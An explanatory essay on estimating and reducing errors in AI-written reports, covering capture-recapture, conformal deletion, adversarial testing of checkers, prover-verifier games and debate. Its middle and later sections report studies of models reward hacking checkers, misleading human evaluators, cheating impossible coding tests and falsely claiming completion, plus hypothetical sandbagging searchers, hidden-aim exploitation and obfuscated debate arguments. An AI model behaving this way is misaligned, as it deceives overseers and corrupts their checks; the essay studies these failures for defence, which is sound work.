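For the 300-claim report, this gives an estimate of 29.1 errors in total, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 35. The reviewers have already found 25, so between zero and ten could remain.

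The method underestimates the number of errors if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If they have 15 errors in common instead of 11, the estimated total falls to about 22. They have found 21 different errors, so the estimate implies that one remains when there are really nine. The Chapman interval also narrows, to between about 20 and 23, which makes the estimate look more precise even though it is further from the true total.

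This can happen even if neither reviewer influences the other. Suppose 15 of the 30 errors are so obvious that both reviewers always find them, and each reviewer has a separate 20% chance of finding each of the other 15. On average, each reviewer then finds 18 errors, and between 15 and 16 of these are found by both. Researchers have developed versions of the method for bugs that vary in how hard they are to find, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses some of these versions to estimate the number of bugs left in software. These versions help when the differences are moderate, but they cannot reveal errors that no reviewer could find.

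The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on numbers and the other on verdicts, they may find 18 errors each, with only six in common. Together they have found all 30 errors, but the method gives an estimate of 54. The estimate also rises if the reviewers describe the same error differently, because the overlap then looks smaller than it is. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists correct matching among the assumptions of the basic method. Another assumption is that the population does not change between the two counts, so nobody should correct the text until both reviewers have finished.

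The method also gives no useful estimate when one reviewer finds nothing. If the other finds 12 errors, the basic formula divides by zero, and the Chapman estimator gives a total of 12, as if that reviewer had found every error.

Chang and Zhang show that the overlap between AI reviewers' findings can still give a minimum for the number of items missed when the reviewers tend to find the same ones. The capture-recapture estimate is a minimum if a reviewer is no less likely to find an item that another has found. In their hypothetical example, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. Of the 120, each reviewer alone found 30, each pair found six that the third did not, and all three found 12. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not recommend, the first and second each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another six.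 Under the condition above, all three reviewers must therefore have missed at least 30 × 30 / 6, or 150, acceptable papers.

A high estimate is a good reason to reject a text or keep checking it, at least if the reviewers don't specialize in different kinds of error. A low estimate is a much weaker reason to accept it, because the estimate would also be low if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors. A reader who wants to accept the text should also check a random sample of the claims that neither reviewer flagged.

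The overlap can also help a reader decide whether another reviewer is worth adding. Chang and Zhang prove that if the reviewers are interchangeable, the expected number of new errors that one more would find is at most the number found by exactly one reviewer, divided by the number of reviewers so far. In the original example, only one of the two reviewers found 14 of the errors, so a third like them would find at most seven new ones on average. A different kind of reviewer, such as a doctor who knows the treatment, might find many more.

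### Deleting doubtful claims

Conformal methods delete a text's doubtful claims to make it more reliable. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced this approach in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). It is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns uncertain scores into guarantees.

Suppose a hospital wants a 90% chance that every claim left in an AI-written review is right. It could proceed like this:

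1. The hospital collects 49 similar reviews, splits them into claims, and has people mark each claim as right or wrong.
2. A model gives every claim a confidence score.
3. For each review, the hospital notes the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim, or zero if there is none. Deleting every claim with that score or a lower one would remove all the errors.
4. It puts these 49 scores in order, from lowest to highest, and uses the 45th as the cut-off.
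5. It deletes every claim in the new review that scores no higher than the cut-off.

The new review is the 50th. If it resembles the other 49, its highest-scoring wrong claim is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the order. In 45 of those places, its score is no higher than the cut-off, so the chance of deleting every error is at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, but with poor scores the hospital has to delete more correct claims.

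Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, and report that it could guarantee 80% to 90% reliability while keeping most of the original text. Long texts are harder, because a single error that scores above the cut-off is enough to leave the text with a mistake. If a report has 30 errors with independent scores, the cut-off has to catch each one with a probability of about 99.65% to have a 90% chance of catching them all. A checker with a recall of 60% is far below this, so the hospital would probably have to delete a large part of the 300-claim report.

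Deletion can also make a report misleading. Suppose the model is less confident about unfavourable verdicts, perhaps because those studies are harder to interpret, and the method deletes 25 of them along with five favourable ones. Every remaining verdict may be right, but the share of favourable verdicts has risen from 67% to 88% (61 of 69). The hospital should keep a list of what it deletes and check whether the deletions favour one side.

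The guarantee also depends on new texts resembling the ones that people marked. It may fail if the hospital switches to a new model or moves from heart disease to psychiatry. Even without such a change, it holds only on average. If 80% of the reviews are on easy topics and 97.5% of those are free of errors, the method can meet its 90% target even though only 60% of the hard ones are free of errors.

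Later work deals with some of these problems. *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) adjusts the guarantee to the type of text and weakens it when a strong one would require deleting too much. It also improves the confidence scores so that the method keeps more correct claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to arguments by keeping a step only if the remaining text also contains the steps it depends on.

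When small errors accumulate, limiting their number may be more useful than trying to remove them all. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes how to set the cut-off so that the average amount of a chosen kind of error stays below a limit. The hospital could set the limit at an average of five wrong claims per review, which would require far fewer deletions. But one review in ten could still have 20 wrong claims, so the hospital would need a separate check before relying on any single review.

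## Testing a checker by searching for flawed texts that pass it

A checker's recall depends on the texts it is measured on. If an AI system chooses texts that pass the checker, or learns to write them, the errors in those texts will be mainly ones the checker misses, so its recall on them will be lower.

Suppose a draft of the 300-claim report has 30 errors. Fifteen are wrong numbers, which the checker catches 90% of the time, and 15 are wrongly favourable verdicts, which it catches 10% of the time. On average it finds 13.5 + 1.5 = 15 errors, a recall of 50%. The AI system then writes more drafts and submits the one in which the checker reports the fewest errors. This draft has only 3 wrong numbers but still has 15 wrongly favourable verdicts. The checker now finds on average 2.7 + 1.5 = 4.2 of the 18 errors, so its recall has fallen to 23%, although nobody has changed the checker.

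Selection made the new draft more accurate than the old one. But about 14 errors remain unreported, nearly all of them wrong verdicts. A reader who still assumes a recall of 50% would take the four reported errors to be half of about eight, and expect only four more. With 15 wrongly favourable verdicts, only 51 studies support the treatment, and two more such errors would reverse the recommendation.

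### Early evidence of over-optimisation

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's preferences to score answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of answers changes as their scores rise. Human ratings are expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one. They then optimised answers against a small reward model, either by choosing the highest-scoring of many answers or by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well. With both methods, true quality first rose and then fell.

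When they chose the best of n answers, the gain in true quality followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

Here α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the chosen answers are from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If choosing among 10 drafts gave the best results, the formula implies that choosing among about 740 would be no better than taking the first.

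Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally and follow normal distributions, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, so more selection still helps. A consistent bias in the scores could explain the fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. For example, if a checker prefers confident verdicts, an AI system can raise its score by removing justified doubts from all 99 verdicts.

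More training data makes a reward model harder to over-optimise, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Doubling the gain would require quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to about a trillion. If checkers behave like reward models, collecting more examples of errors will improve a checker but won't make it safe to optimise texts much harder against it.

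The same thing can happen when people do the checking. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitated human approval and then asked people to judge the answers. They had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program. In the three experiments, training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on one of the two versions of the reading task and by 18 points on the programming task.

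The programming task shows how this happened. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. This is the same shift as in the draft with 12 fewer wrong numbers. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. However, the models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors.

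### Results from 2026

The best recent evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, an AI checker decided which criteria on a list each answer met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later judged the same answers by the same criteria.

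Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the checker had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the true share of wrong marks may be higher.

| Checker used in training | Agreement with panel before training (medical, science) | New marks that were wrong, medical | New marks that were wrong, science |
|---|---|---|---|
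| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On medical answers, the two checkers were only nine points apart before training. By the end, about two-thirds of the weaker checker's new marks were wrong, compared with about a fifth of the stronger one's. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger checker was still improving when training ended.

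Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, and these proportions hardly changed during training. In a third of the cases, the checker accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In others, it accepted content that it had inferred, or that was merely on the right topic. Fixing a few kinds of mistake might therefore prevent most of the wrong marks.

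Even with the better checker, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The criteria mostly rewarded including things, and an answer that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong. An AI system that learned to satisfy a list of required topics could make the 300-claim report worse in the same way.

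Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the trained model write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without them. This gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The checker's own score did not work as a warning sign because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

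*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score peaked and then declined. The paper's method randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to fit its answers to one fixed list. But if the checker always makes the same mistake on a criterion, the model can still exploit it whenever that criterion is included.

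Whether a model can learn to trigger a checker's errors seems to matter more than how common the errors are, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow training. In one study, a model whose rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. However, another model's training collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger can stall or ruin its training even if they are rare at first.

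A checker can also get worse because the AI system it checks gets better. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They suspect that tests on fixed sets of answers understate the problem, but add that nobody has measured this directly during training. The growing share of wrong marks in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment fits their suspicion.

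Larger and newer models also sometimes try to pass the check instead of doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of its attempts. People can still catch many such cases easily, but those on tasks with no clear test of success may be harder to catch.

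### Searching for flawed texts on purpose

Developers can use the same kind of optimisation to test a checker. Planted errors show how well a checker finds errors that someone has thought of, while a search can reveal errors that nobody expected it to miss. For the 300-claim report, a test could go like this:

1. The testers decide what counts as a harmful text. This might be a review that recommends the treatment although fewer than 50 of the 99 studies support it. To test for accumulated error, they can add that no single correction may be enough to change the recommendation.
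2. A second model searches for reviews that meet this definition and pass the checker. It works on sets of studies for which experts have already agreed on the right verdicts.
3. People who have not seen the checker's results compare each successful review with the studies and confirm that the recommendation is wrong.
4. The developers find out why the checker passed these reviews and repair it. They also run it on sound reviews, because a checker that rejects everything would pass this test and be useless.
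5. The second model searches again on sets of studies that neither it nor the checker has seen.

Independent confirmation is necessary because the search will also turn up texts that count as harmful only because of mistakes in the definition of harm. If a program wrongly labels some sound reviews as harmful, the second model can meet its goal by writing those. Adding AI judges is a poor substitute for using people, since the AI judges' errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

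Testing the repaired checker on new cases shows whether the repair worked in general. Suppose 40 of 200 harmful reviews pass the checker before the repair. Afterwards, only 5 of the same 200 pass, but 35 of 200 new ones do. The checker has then mostly learned to recognise the old examples.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, built a cycle of this kind into language model training, following a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. A large model, the *prover*, solves school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The prover's task is to write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role.

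The game has two aims. *Completeness* means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, a stable outcome exists exactly when both aims can be fully met. Real models can meet both aims only approximately.

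In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on an equal mixture of right and wrong solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds. They then train the prover against this verifier, using different problems. When a solution scores above the average for its batch, the difference is its reward if it fits the prover's role and its penalty if it does not. All other solutions get a reward of −1, whether or not they fit the role.

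The researchers also tried a reward that put being right or wrong ahead of convincing the verifier, but training went less well. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about mathematics. A search for flawed reviews could fail in the same way if the flawed ones shared a recognisable style.

To see whether the verifiers had become more robust, the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, using three reward rules. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted attacks under all three rules after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps tested. One with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable under two of the rules until the fifth round. Verifiers much smaller than that, or as large as the prover, gave poor results.

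The wrong solutions became subtler over the rounds, from early ones that often contained several obvious mistakes to later ones that were mostly sound except for a flaw in one place. The later solutions are useful for training a checker to find a single hidden mistake, but not accumulated error. Training does little to make a prover spread its errors out when one is enough, so the definition of harm for the 300-claim report should exclude reviews that a single correction would fix.

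People given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work as the provers' training went on. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the researchers warn that this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. Making solutions easy to check also reduced accuracy, as the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to get the right answer.

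School mathematics problems have known answers, so the researchers could always tell whether a solution was wrong. A new review of 99 studies has no answer key, so testers would have to use older reviews that experts have checked, and hope that the verifier works as well on new ones.

### A critic of the critic

A checker can also learn to satisfy its own training signal without doing its job. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met this problem when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Experts gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The checker wrote an analysis of the proof and predicted the score, and its reward was

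1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This rewards a checker for giving a faulty proof a low score, even if the faults it describes do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a checker that invented faults received little reward. The average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, so part of the rise could reflect analyses that it rated higher without their being better.

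The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Proof quality counts for 76% of its reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. The model gets 0 if it rates a fatally flawed proof as perfect, 0.24 if it gives that proof a 0 and explains the flaw correctly, and 1 if the proof is perfect and the assessment is accurate. It therefore gets the most reward by fixing its errors, and the next most by reporting them.

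As the proofs became harder to check, Shao and colleagues automated the expert scoring. The checker analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier examined every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no reported faults, the proof got full marks. Shao and colleagues sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. This process replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training.

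A meta-verifier mainly reduces false alarms. In the earlier example of a checker with 60% recall, it could clear most of the 14 or so correct claims that the checker flagged. It would not find the 12 missed errors, because it checks only the faults that the checker reported.

For the hardest problems, the system kept writing and revising proofs until one passed 64 separate checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of catching a certain flaw, about 4% of proofs with that flaw would pass all 64. That is about 38 in every 1,000, and the system can write thousands of proofs. A flaw that the checker never notices would pass the checks every time.

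This kind of selection worked well in mathematics contests. Human experts who marked the final proofs judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Heavy selection against a checker can produce good results when the checker is strong and the system is able to produce a sound answer. However, contest problems have short, self-contained solutions that the checker can judge without outside evidence.

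### What a failed search shows

If a search finds no harmful text that passes the checker, the testers know only that the checker withstood that search method, with that budget, on those cases. If a second model makes 300 independent attempts and all fail, the testers can say with 95% confidence that a further attempt of the same kind has less than about a 1% chance of success.

That may not be low enough. If the true chance is 0.1%, all 300 attempts will fail about 74% of the time. An AI system that writes 5,000 drafts and submits any that passes would still succeed more than 99% of the time. The 1% limit also doesn't apply to a different search method, or to a stronger model that learns from its failures. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

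A search can also fail because the second model is bad at searching or is deliberately holding back. Testers can test its searching ability by running the same search on a checker with a known weakness. If the model doesn't find that weakness, its failure against the real checker is only weak evidence that the checker is sound. A model that holds back only in the real test is harder to detect.

A successful search is much easier to interpret than an unsuccessful one, since one confirmed harmful text proves that the checker can fail. But it does not show how often such texts occur in ordinary use. To estimate that, someone still has to check a random sample of the AI system's normal output.

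### Free choices that serve another end

An AI system can also serve a hidden aim without making any claim that a checker should reject. Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the *exploitable search problem* in *Unexploitable search*. It arises in tasks such as research advice and programming, where many answers are acceptable. A system with a hidden aim could always choose the acceptable answer that best serves that aim. Pfau and Irving consider tasks where one bad answer does little damage but many together could do a lot.

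The 30 studies with mixed results in the earlier example left the AI system this kind of freedom. To block the treatment, it could count all 30 as unfavourable, which would leave 49 studies supporting it and reverse the recommendation. If it classified each mixed result by tossing a coin, the chance of all 30 being counted as unfavourable would be about one in a billion.

This is the idea behind *unexploitable search*, which tries to make a system choose at random among equally good answers. Pfau and Irving ask how far a system can raise a hidden score while doing almost as well as possible on a visible one, which people can measure. Rewarding randomness directly may not work, because a system could vary its wording, or the names of variables in a program, and leave the important choices unchanged. Requiring each answer to match a random code has a similar weakness. AISI notes that a system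 could choose an answer and keep rewording it until it matches the code.

Pfau and Irving instead propose a game between two AI systems, a writer and a challenger:

1. The challenger secretly picks a test that labels some answers as bad.
2. The writer produces an answer without seeing the test.
3. If the test does not label the answer as bad, the writer wins.
4. If it does, the challenger wins only if it can produce a similarly good answer that its test accepts.

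Suppose there are four equally good answers. If the writer gives one of them 70% of the time, the challenger can pick a test that rejects only that answer and win 70% of the time. If the writer chooses evenly, the challenger can win only 25% of the time with such a test. The writer therefore does best by choosing evenly, even though nobody knows what hidden aim it might have.

Even in theory, this guarantees little. Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar visible score. Choosing evenly then makes at least half of the answers good. The guarantee also requires players with unlimited computing power, and Pfau and Irving do not know how well the game would work without that. If the writer and challenger shared a hidden aim, they might cooperate instead of competing.

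One commenter on the proposal objects that the game could make a well-behaved system worse. The challenger could pick tests that reject good answers, so a writer that would always have given good answers might have to give bad ones up to half the time. The reply distinguishes three aims: keeping answers varied, stopping many choices from serving the same hidden goal, and preventing harmful answers altogether. According to the reply, the first two are realistic, but the third needs a very strong assumption that probably fails for security holes hidden in code. The second aim matters most for accumulated error, because 17 wrong verdicts that favor different conclusions would not reverse the recommendation.

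The same commenter would prefer to keep the system's answers close to what a careful human would write, since an answer that serves a hidden aim would probably look unusual for a person. The reply is that this could limit the system to human ability and would need a steady supply of skilled people. To test their method, Pfau and Irving suggest training a model to write code with security holes, then training it on the game and seeing whether the holes become as rare as before. AISI also lists as an open question whether anyone could prove that a system makes no use of its free choices.

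Random choice also cannot determine the right answer. If mixed results ought to count as unfavourable, only 49 studies support the treatment, but coin tosses would count an average of 64 as supportive, and the review would wrongly recommend it. For a choice this important, the reader should write the rule before the AI system sees the studies, and use random choice only where no rule applies.

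## Debate: letting a second AI system contest the text

A reader can also have a second AI system argue against a text. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue over a claim before a weaker *judge*, who may be a person or a less capable model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* for questions that are too hard for people to check directly. Their procedure has four steps:

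1. Both systems see a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate.

Neither system has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. Developers would use debates to train a model against copies of itself, and could later use its answers without a debate each time. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model that learns to win debates should learn to be honest.

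### One disputed study

A debate can be short because the challenger has to dispute only one part of the other side's case. Suppose one AI system defends the count of 66 favourable studies in the 300-claim report and another challenges it:

1. The defender says that 34 of the 66 are among studies 1 to 50 and 32 are among studies 51 to 99. The challenger disputes the 34.
2. The defender says that 17 of these are among studies 1 to 25 and 17 are among studies 26 to 50. The challenger disputes the second group.
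3. After about seven divisions, only study 41 is left. The defender says it supports the treatment because relapses fell by 30%.
4. The challenger replies that relapses fell only in patients under 60, and that the trial found no benefit for patients as a whole.
5. If the defender denies this, the judge opens the table of results in study 41 and decides who is right.

The judge reads one table and does a few additions instead of reading 99 studies. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the primes below a very large number, where the judge has to add up counts and then check whether a single number is prime.

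The challenger has shown that 66 is wrong, but the true count could still be 65. The debate therefore needs a rule for how much one error matters, and neither obvious rule suits a long text. If one wrong verdict is enough to win, the challenger can defeat almost any report with 300 claims, even a good one. If an error counts only when it would reverse the recommendation by itself, no challenge will defeat a report with 17 wrongly favourable verdicts.

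The challenger could instead give its own count, such as 49, and narrow the dispute to a study that only one debater counted. This works if one debater has judged every study correctly. But suppose the true count is 60, so the defender has misjudged six studies and the challenger 11. The challenger can steer the dispute to one of the defender's six errors and win, even though the recommendation is right.

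Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence. The challenger could then attack a doubtful verdict only if the defender had been too confident in it. They warn that this needs testing, because people find such arguments hard to judge. Debate handles evidence well when the pieces simply add up, but may not when they combine in more complicated ways, such as when they are correlated.

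### What debate can do in theory

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a computer program that can do only a moderate amount of work. On its own, such a judge can check any answer that comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, it can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE.

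The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, the defender needs the correct count for every group of studies, and the challenger has to know which group contains an error. This is realistic for 99 studies, which both can read beforehand, but not for counting the primes below a number with hundreds of digits. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach this limit.

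### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In an *obfuscated argument*, neither debater can locate the flaw, though both may know there is one. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions.

Suppose a defender presents a 100-step argument whose conclusion depends on every step, and one step is wrong. The challenger has good reasons to think the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. If it picks a step at random, it finds the error 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step, just as it would in a sound argument. A dishonest challenger could also claim that a sound argument has an error somewhere, and the judge couldn't easily tell the two cases apart.

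Checking more steps raises the judge's confidence only slowly. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw, one correct step raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to 50.3%. Fifty correct steps raise it to 67%, and it takes 95 to reach 95%. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, each extra check also gives the judge another chance to reject a true claim. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, a sound argument will pass 95 checks only about 38% of the time. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable.

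Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that is not prime but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, who could probably see that it relies on something much harder to establish than the honest argument does, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

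A debater can write an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. It chooses a supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, and then defends that claim in the same way. If every part of the argument is split in two this way, and the flaw is equally likely to be in either half, seven rounds produce 128 parts, each with less than a 1% chance of containing the flaw.

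Judges cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest physics argument that had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. On the parts the judge would have to decide, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

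Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. The majority vote in the 300-claim report is robust, because the recommendation is wrong only if at least 17 of the 66 favourable verdicts are wrong. In that case, ten random checks of those verdicts will find at least one error about 96% of the time, whereas ten random checks of the 100-step argument will find its one flaw only 10% of the time. So the vote is much easier to check than the 100-step argument, provided that someone who opens a study can recognise a wrong verdict.

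### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate partly addresses this problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even if the opponent's is unlimited. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is.

"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" gives the example of an AI-written legal contract. A single misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read every contract that a model writes in training would be far too expensive. In a doubly-efficient debate, one model sets out its reasoning in full, another looks for a mistake, and people judge only a small part of the dispute. In the simplest form of the result, a task that takes T steps and S units of memory requires work proportional to T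 log T from the debaters and S log T from the judge. The number of human judgements stays the same however many steps the task has.

The drawback is that a model must be able to write out the full argument, in steps that careful people could in principle check. A challenger can then go through all 100 steps of the 100-step argument instead of guessing, but it also has to recognise the wrong step. The theory assumes that both debaters have access to human judgements, so in practice they have to predict what a human judge would say about each step.

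Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they can defend, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For instance, a doctor who has seen hundreds of similar trials might distrust a new one but have no short argument for why. They also note that if there is enough computing power to check every step, a trained checker could read the whole argument. The main advantage of debate is then that it saves human time.

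### Steps that are plausible one at a time

In the original proposal, the closest match to accumulated error is a debate about a process with random steps, such as a weather simulation. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could choose the random part of each step so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. A challenger who may dispute only one step would then have no implausible step to dispute.

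The AI system could use the same trick on the 30 studies with mixed results in the 300-claim report. If it counts all 30 as favourable, a judge who sees only study 41 will accept its verdict on that study. Irving and colleagues suggest two replies. The challenger could point to a total that looks implausible, such as 30 favourable verdicts out of 30 doubtful cases. Or it could present an equally plausible version of the review with a different recommendation, for example by counting all 30 as unfavourable. But a dishonest challenger could use the second reply against a reasonable review, and Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

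Barnes and Christiano address a similar trick, in which every claim is correct but together they are misleading. Under their rules, each round also includes a question about which answer the claims support, so the challenger can dispute the overall impression instead of a single claim. In the 300-claim report, the challenger could use this to object to the pattern in the 30 verdicts, but the judge would have to assess all 30 together.

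### What the experiments found

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a simple image classifier. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six that the programs chose.

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) later had judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage, which suggests the debaters helped partly by quoting it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains.

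*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler form of debate with newer models. One model proposes a solution, and a critic can agree or disagree with it. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The main comparison was with a setup in which the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

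The researchers scored the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two scores (macro-F1), so a judge could not score well by accepting everything. The table shows how many percentage points debate added to this average. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, first without a critic and then with one.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking |
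|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

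Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the whole debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. A second proposer arguing independently did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the critic's advantage there did not come only from extra computing power. These results are good evidence that an independent critic helps, but weak evidence for the back-and-forth that the theory relies on. Elasky and colleagues note that later statements might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

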